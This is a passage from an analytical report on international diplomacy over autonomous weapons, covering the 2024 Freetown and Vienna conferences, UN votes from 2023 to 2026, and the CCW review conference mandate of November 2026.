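"Commit" is firmer than the Belén communiqué's "acknowledge the need". The fourth commitment is muddled because it describes a common position as both already set out and still to be reached. The communiqué also leaves the content of the treaty open. Unlike the CARICOM Declaration, it does not propose banning weapons that target people. Although it expresses concern about trafficking, it does not call for specific limits on selling or transferring autonomous weapons.

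The Freetown communiqué cites the texts from Belén and Port of Spain, the new UN resolution and Guterres's call for a treaty. It also cites a 2021 statement in which the African Group, the continent's bloc in disarmament talks, asked the GGE for a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations to ensure meaningful human control. African states had made the same basic demand in Geneva two years before the Belén conference. The communiqué restates it on behalf of a smaller group of countries and adds a stronger argument about armed groups.

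### Who was in Freetown

The communiqué was issued on behalf of "representatives of ECOWAS Member States" but names none of them, and no attendance list has been found. The Sierra Leonean foreign ministry referred to visiting ECOWAS foreign ministers in the plural, but Conteh names only one, Mamadou Tangara of The Gambia. The published accounts therefore confirm the presence of only two member states by name, Sierra Leone and The Gambia.

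The gap matters most for Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger. Their military governments announced in January 2024 that they were leaving ECOWAS, but the three countries were still formally members in April. No account of the conference mentions a delegation from any of them. They may have attended, but there is little basis for counting them as supporters of the communiqué.

The UN votes of Mali, Niger and Burkina Faso give no reason to assume that they agreed with the communiqué. Mali voted against resolution 78/241 in both committee and plenary, Niger voted against it in committee and abstained in the plenary, and Burkina Faso voted for it both times. Of the 12 other members, ten voted for the draft in committee, The Gambia said afterwards that it had meant to, and Benin did not vote. Article 36's *Sierra Leone Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspect* says accurately that "ECOWAS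 states" endorsed the communiqué, but the evidence does not show that all 15 did.

### Vienna, April 2024

Austria held the largest meeting yet on autonomous weapons, "Humanity at the Crossroads", at the Hofburg palace in Vienna on 29 and 30 April. It drew more than 1,000 participants, including delegates from 144 states. Austria's foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, called this "the 'Oppenheimer moment' of our generation", after the physicist who led the development of the atomic bomb. He urged states to agree on rules while they could still act in advance, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Vienna conference affirms commitment to new international law*.

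The foreign ministers of Costa Rica and Sierra Leone, both earlier hosts, spoke on the opening panels. Officials from those two countries and the Philippines, another earlier host, each helped to chair a later panel. Russia, China and the United States also addressed the conference, according to the speakers' list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

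Austria issued a chair's summary at the end of the Vienna conference. According to Human Rights Watch's *Resounding Support for a 'Killer Robots' Treaty* (2024), the summary "affirms our strong commitment" to work urgently for "an international legal instrument to regulate autonomous weapons systems". It also states that human control "must prevail in the use of force" and calls the targeting of people "a most pressing ethical issue".

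The word "our" caused some confusion. The newspaper Dawn reported that "the group" had affirmed this commitment, but the delegations had not adopted the text together. The Austrian Foreign Ministry had announced in the programme that a "chair's outcome document" would be presented at the closing session and that Austria would submit it for the Secretary-General's report. A government that attended and disagreed with the summary had no occasion to vote against it. Stop Killer Robots nevertheless took the wide attendance as a clear sign of growing agreement that new binding rules were needed. Russia's presence alone makes that doubtful, since Russia had told the First Committee six months earlier that it opposed any binding instrument.

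*Strong Support at Conference for 'Killer Robot' Regulation* (Klare, 2024) lists Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States as participants in Vienna that still considered the CCW the most appropriate forum. It gives a longer list of governments that wanted to negotiate a treaty, including Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Chile, Egypt, Germany, Mexico, New Zealand, Pakistan and South Africa.

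Klare writes that most of the states represented took the second view and appeared to favour abandoning the CCW. Both claims need caution. Reaching Critical Will lists only 56 governments as delivering statements from the floor, and a few more had ministers or officials on the opening panels, so well over half of the 144 states said nothing in public. States could also want a treaty without wanting to abandon the CCW. Pakistan, one of Klare's examples, had asked for a CCW protocol only six months before.

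Schallenberg claimed a "strong convergence" on banning weapons that are ethically unacceptable or that nobody could use lawfully, and on regulating the rest. The ban on unlawful weapons was the easiest part to accept. The United States told the UN that year that humanitarian law "already provides the applicable framework of prohibitions and regulations" for using autonomous weapons in armed conflict. "Prohibitions and regulations" was the treaty supporters' own phrase, which the United States applied to existing law. States disagreed mainly over what else to ban on ethical grounds and whether that required a treaty.

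In its submission to the Secretary-General, Austria called for a treaty by 2026 that would ban weapons whose effects people cannot explain, predict or sufficiently control, and weapons that target people "in a manner that violates the dignity and worth of the human person". Unlike the CARICOM Declaration, this wording leaves room to argue that some weapons could target people acceptably. Austria also viewed voluntary norms more favourably than its campaigning allies did. It called the REAIM summits and the US declaration "complementary and valuable", whereas Human Rights Watch said after the Vienna conference that such measures "only pave the way for a future of automated killing".

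In *GGE LAWS Statement Chair Vienna AWS Conference*, the GGE's new chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that the meetings from Costa Rica to Sierra Leone had been "of immense value" and said he hoped they would strengthen the work "within the GGE". He pointed out that the countries that mattered most in developing these weapons took part in the GGE. A treaty process elsewhere could not count on their participation.

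He also reported that the CCW parties had given the group a more specific and ambitious mandate than before. The group was to finish its work by the end of 2025 if possible and report to the Seventh Review Conference in 2026. In March, however, its members still disagreed about whether they needed to define the weapons and whether existing humanitarian law was sufficient. "We can't work miracles," in den Bosch said, though he thought progress was possible. The group was due to meet again in August. By then, the United Nations had published the Secretary-General's report for the Assembly to debate in the autumn.

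## UN votes, later REAIM summits and the Geneva decision of November 2026

### Votes in the General Assembly, 2024 to 2026

The General Assembly took up the Secretary-General's report in autumn 2024. Over the next two years, supporters of a treaty asked for a little more each time. Resolution 79/62 of December 2024 called for informal consultations in New York the following year. In *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, Stop Killer Robots welcomed them as the first talks on the subject to include all states, among them the Caribbean governments that had no vote in the CCW. The consultations, held on 12 and 13 May 2025, had no negotiating mandate.

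In resolution 80/57 of December 2025, the General Assembly called on the CCW parties to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations" (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). On 29 October 2026, the First Committee dropped the word "future" and called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Løvold (2026) reported that vote in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, an article in Spoiler Alert, a newsletter sympathetic to a treaty.

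| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenary, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | For |
| Plenary, December 2024 | 166 | 3: Belarus, North Korea, Russia | 15 | For |
| Plenary, December 2025 | 164 | 6: Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | 7 | Against |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5: Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | 9 | Against |

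Support held steady as the resolutions of 2025 and 2026 came closer to demanding treaty negotiations, but the United States, which had never wanted such negotiations, changed sides. The stronger wording cannot fully explain the change, because in 2025 the United States also turned against a separate resolution on military AI in general, which proposed no treaty and which it had supported a year earlier. The US delegation said that this resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) connects the change to President Trump's aim of winning a race for dominance in AI.

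The list of abstaining states also changed. In 2024 it included Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). None of the six had opposed the 2023 resolution or abstained on it. Ukraine is at war with Russia and the other five are close to it, which may have made them wary of limits on weapons they might need. By December 2025, Poland was the only one of the six still abstaining. India voted against the first resolution, abstained on the second, and neither opposed the third nor abstained on it.

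### REAIM after The Hague

At the second REAIM summit on military AI, held in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states endorsed a non-binding Blueprint for Action. The United States was among them, but China, which had endorsed the call to action in The Hague, was not. The third summit met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, and only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed its text. China did not endorse it, and neither did the United States, although it had promoted voluntary norms instead of a treaty in 2023.

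Most other governments seem to have treated the two tracks as compatible, as Luxembourg and Austria did. The UN votes of December 2025 allow a broader comparison, because the Netherlands and South Korea, which founded REAIM, also introduced the resolution on military AI. It passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. All ten states that opposed it or abstained also withheld support from the resolution on autonomous weapons that day. None of the six conference hosts opposed either resolution or abstained on it. If governments saw the tracks as rivals, some should have backed the military AI resolution and rejected the weapons text. Only China, Poland and Türkiye came close, by abstaining on the weapons text alone.

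### The GGE's text of September 2026

In Geneva, the GGE had been working since 2024 on a "rolling text", a draft that its Dutch chair revised after each round of comments. The group's mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature". States could therefore agree on the elements without agreeing to put them in a treaty.

Supporters of a treaty tried to make the draft a basis for negotiations. Brazil spoke for 42 states in September 2025 and for 47 a year later, and the African Group called the text "a sufficient foundation for negotiations" at the final session. In *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots, counted 76 states that took this position. Seventy of them were CCW parties, a majority of the convention's 128.

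The group adopted its report at the end of that session, in early September 2026. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapons system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator, in a way that results in loss of life. This was a real advance, because states had been unable for years to agree on what such a system was. The phrase about loss of life is closer to the position of China and Israel, which wanted to keep the word "lethal", than to Austria's.

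In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, Aurel Sari thinks the wording leaves important questions open. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon. That test would include a missile launcher but not a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without the station. The chair said that "operating together" meant the same thing, but Sari doubts it. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and any of several weapons may fire, and the combination can change from one attack to the next. The definition depends on what a system can do, so a sensor could count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it might feed data to one. Governments might then have to review the legality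 of equipment that was not designed as a weapon.

The word "intervention" is another likely source of dispute, because it could include a merely nominal human role.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the report did not reflect all the group's progress but was enough to begin negotiations. The report fell short largely because of Russian and American amendments. According to Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, these deleted or weakened provisions that had wide support.

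### Competing mandates

The GGE's own mandate was about to expire, so the CCW parties had to decide at their review conference in November what should follow. Governments that wanted a treaty put forward two timetables:

- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol ready for that year's annual meeting.
- Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee handling the subject, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by 2028.

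Both proposals would have produced a sixth CCW protocol, so they differed mainly in speed. The shorter timetable would have given opponents less time to stall, but the longer one was perhaps easier for hesitant states to accept. Stop Killer Robots wanted a one-year deadline and said states should reject a mandate for anything less than a protocol.

The United States and Russia preferred open-ended discussions leading to voluntary guidelines. Belgium warned the First Committee that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would "significantly weaken" confidence in the CCW, an argument that could influence only governments that wanted the CCW to succeed as a lawmaking forum.

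### The Seventh Review Conference

When the conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, Russia objected to the European Union's right to speak as an observer and blocked the agenda. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, that the parties never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and met informally all week.

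A clear majority initially backed negotiating a protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that by Thursday evening the proposal's main provisions were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. Some delegations wanted "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol". States had long disagreed over whether humanitarian law is already sufficient, and these delegations wanted the new text mainly to clarify or codify existing law, with new rules only "where necessary".

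On Friday afternoon a "framework protocol" appeared in the draft, although few delegates seemed to know what that would be. During the night the majority gave up the commitment to a protocol, settling first for an instrument with "the presumption of a protocol" and then for one with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft still provided for the parties to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both were gone from the draft.

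The parties finally agreed on Saturday 21 November to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They did not settle whether it would be legally binding or what it would contain.

This was a small step forward from the previous review conference in 2021, when the parties had agreed to elaborate "possible measures". Now they had agreed to produce an instrument. The new mandate does not rule out a protocol, but a single state can still block one. The majority had also given up the two-track structure of prohibitions and regulations on which it had based its case since 2022. Guterres had set 2026 as the year for finishing a treaty, but the parties had not agreed to start negotiating one.

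### The states behind the three communiqués

The regional conferences' contribution to the majority in Geneva depends partly on how many states they brought in. The usual figures for Belén (33), CARICOM (14) and ECOWAS (15) add up to 62, but all 14 independent CARICOM members are also among the 33 Belén states, so the three texts represent at most 48 different states.

Four of these are doubtful: Nicaragua in Belén, and Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger in Freetown. Without them the total is 44, and published accounts list even fewer participants.

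In December 2024, 44 of the 48 states voted for United Nations resolution 79/62, Nicaragua abstained, and Benin, Dominica and Venezuela did not vote. That is 92 percent support, compared with 84 percent among the other 145 UN members. The gap is modest, and the resolution was so easy to support that a vote for it is weak evidence of a government's view of a treaty. A year later Argentina, which had taken part at Belén, joined Nicaragua in abstaining.

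Mali and Niger did change in the expected direction, from opposing the first resolution in committee in 2023 to voting for the second, seven months after the Freetown conference. Neither government is known to have attended the conference, so it may not explain the change.

Many of the 48 also belonged to groups that had called for a treaty before the first conference met. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of about 120 mostly developing countries that includes 41 of the 48, called for a binding instrument at the GGE in 2018. The seven non-members are Argentina, Brazil, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Mexico, Paraguay and Uruguay. Of these, Costa Rica had co-sponsored a draft protocol before it hosted the Belén conference. All 15 ECOWAS states belonged to the African Group when it called for a treaty in 2021.

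On this evidence, the conferences recruited few governments that had no previous link to the demand. But membership of a bloc is weak evidence of a national position. Belarus, India, Iran and North Korea all belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, and each has voted against or abstained on at least one of the Assembly's resolutions. A regional conference devoted to autonomous weapons gave officials more reason to form a view than a bloc statement in Geneva did, particularly in Caribbean states that had no seat there.

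Some governments that took part in the regional conferences were prominent in 2026. Brazil led the joint statements, Mexico and Panama co-sponsored the one-year mandate, Schialer of Peru drafted the two-year one, and Nigeria's defence minister called for rules that preserve meaningful human control. But Brazil and Mexico had already been active on the issue for years. There is little sign that the conferences created the coalition, though they probably helped to keep it together and widen it slightly.

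### Leaving the CCW or staying in it

On the day the review conference ended, Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, called the outcome "an empty agreement" and urged frustrated states to "take the issue elsewhere, to an assembly where their voices will be heard" (Future of Life Institute, *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration*, 2026). Løvold also concluded that states serious about the weapons would have to work outside the CCW.

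They could do this in two main ways. A group of willing governments could negotiate on its own, as groups led by Canada and Norway did on landmines and cluster munitions respectively. Or the General Assembly could vote to open talks, as it did for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Under the second option, Russia and the United States could attend and argue for changes but could not stop the others.

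Supporters of the CCW reply that rules on autonomous weapons will achieve little unless the countries building them accept them. In den Bosch made this point in Vienna, and it has become more pressing as armies use more autonomy in Ukraine. A treaty among states without such weapons might have little effect on how others fight, and might leave its members worried about facing opponents who had not joined. The Mine Ban Treaty is one of the campaigners' main precedents, but Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all moved to leave it in 2025 because of the threat from Russia. The stigma it had attached to mines did not deter states that feared invasion.

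Keeping the military powers in the talks is worthwhile only if it makes them more likely to accept the result. A CCW party can choose which protocols to join, so Russia and the United States could spend years weakening a protocol and then stay out of it. Neither gave much sign of becoming more willing in 2026, when both resisted a commitment to binding rules and Russia would not even accept the word "negotiate".

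Governments would still have to lead a move to another forum, and those that support a treaty do not necessarily support leaving Geneva. Automated Decision Research counts 130 states in favour of a binding instrument, but the 163 states that voted in October asked the CCW to negotiate, and the 47 behind Brazil's statement wanted negotiations "within the CCW". These governments made those choices before the November outcome, and some may now reconsider.

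Rauf told Deen that the states most committed to binding rules were increasingly prepared to go elsewhere if the CCW remained blocked. The new mandate gives them a reason to wait until 2028. Rauf said that whether they begin a process like Norway's on cluster munitions would depend on what the next two years of talks produce and on the majority's political will to act.
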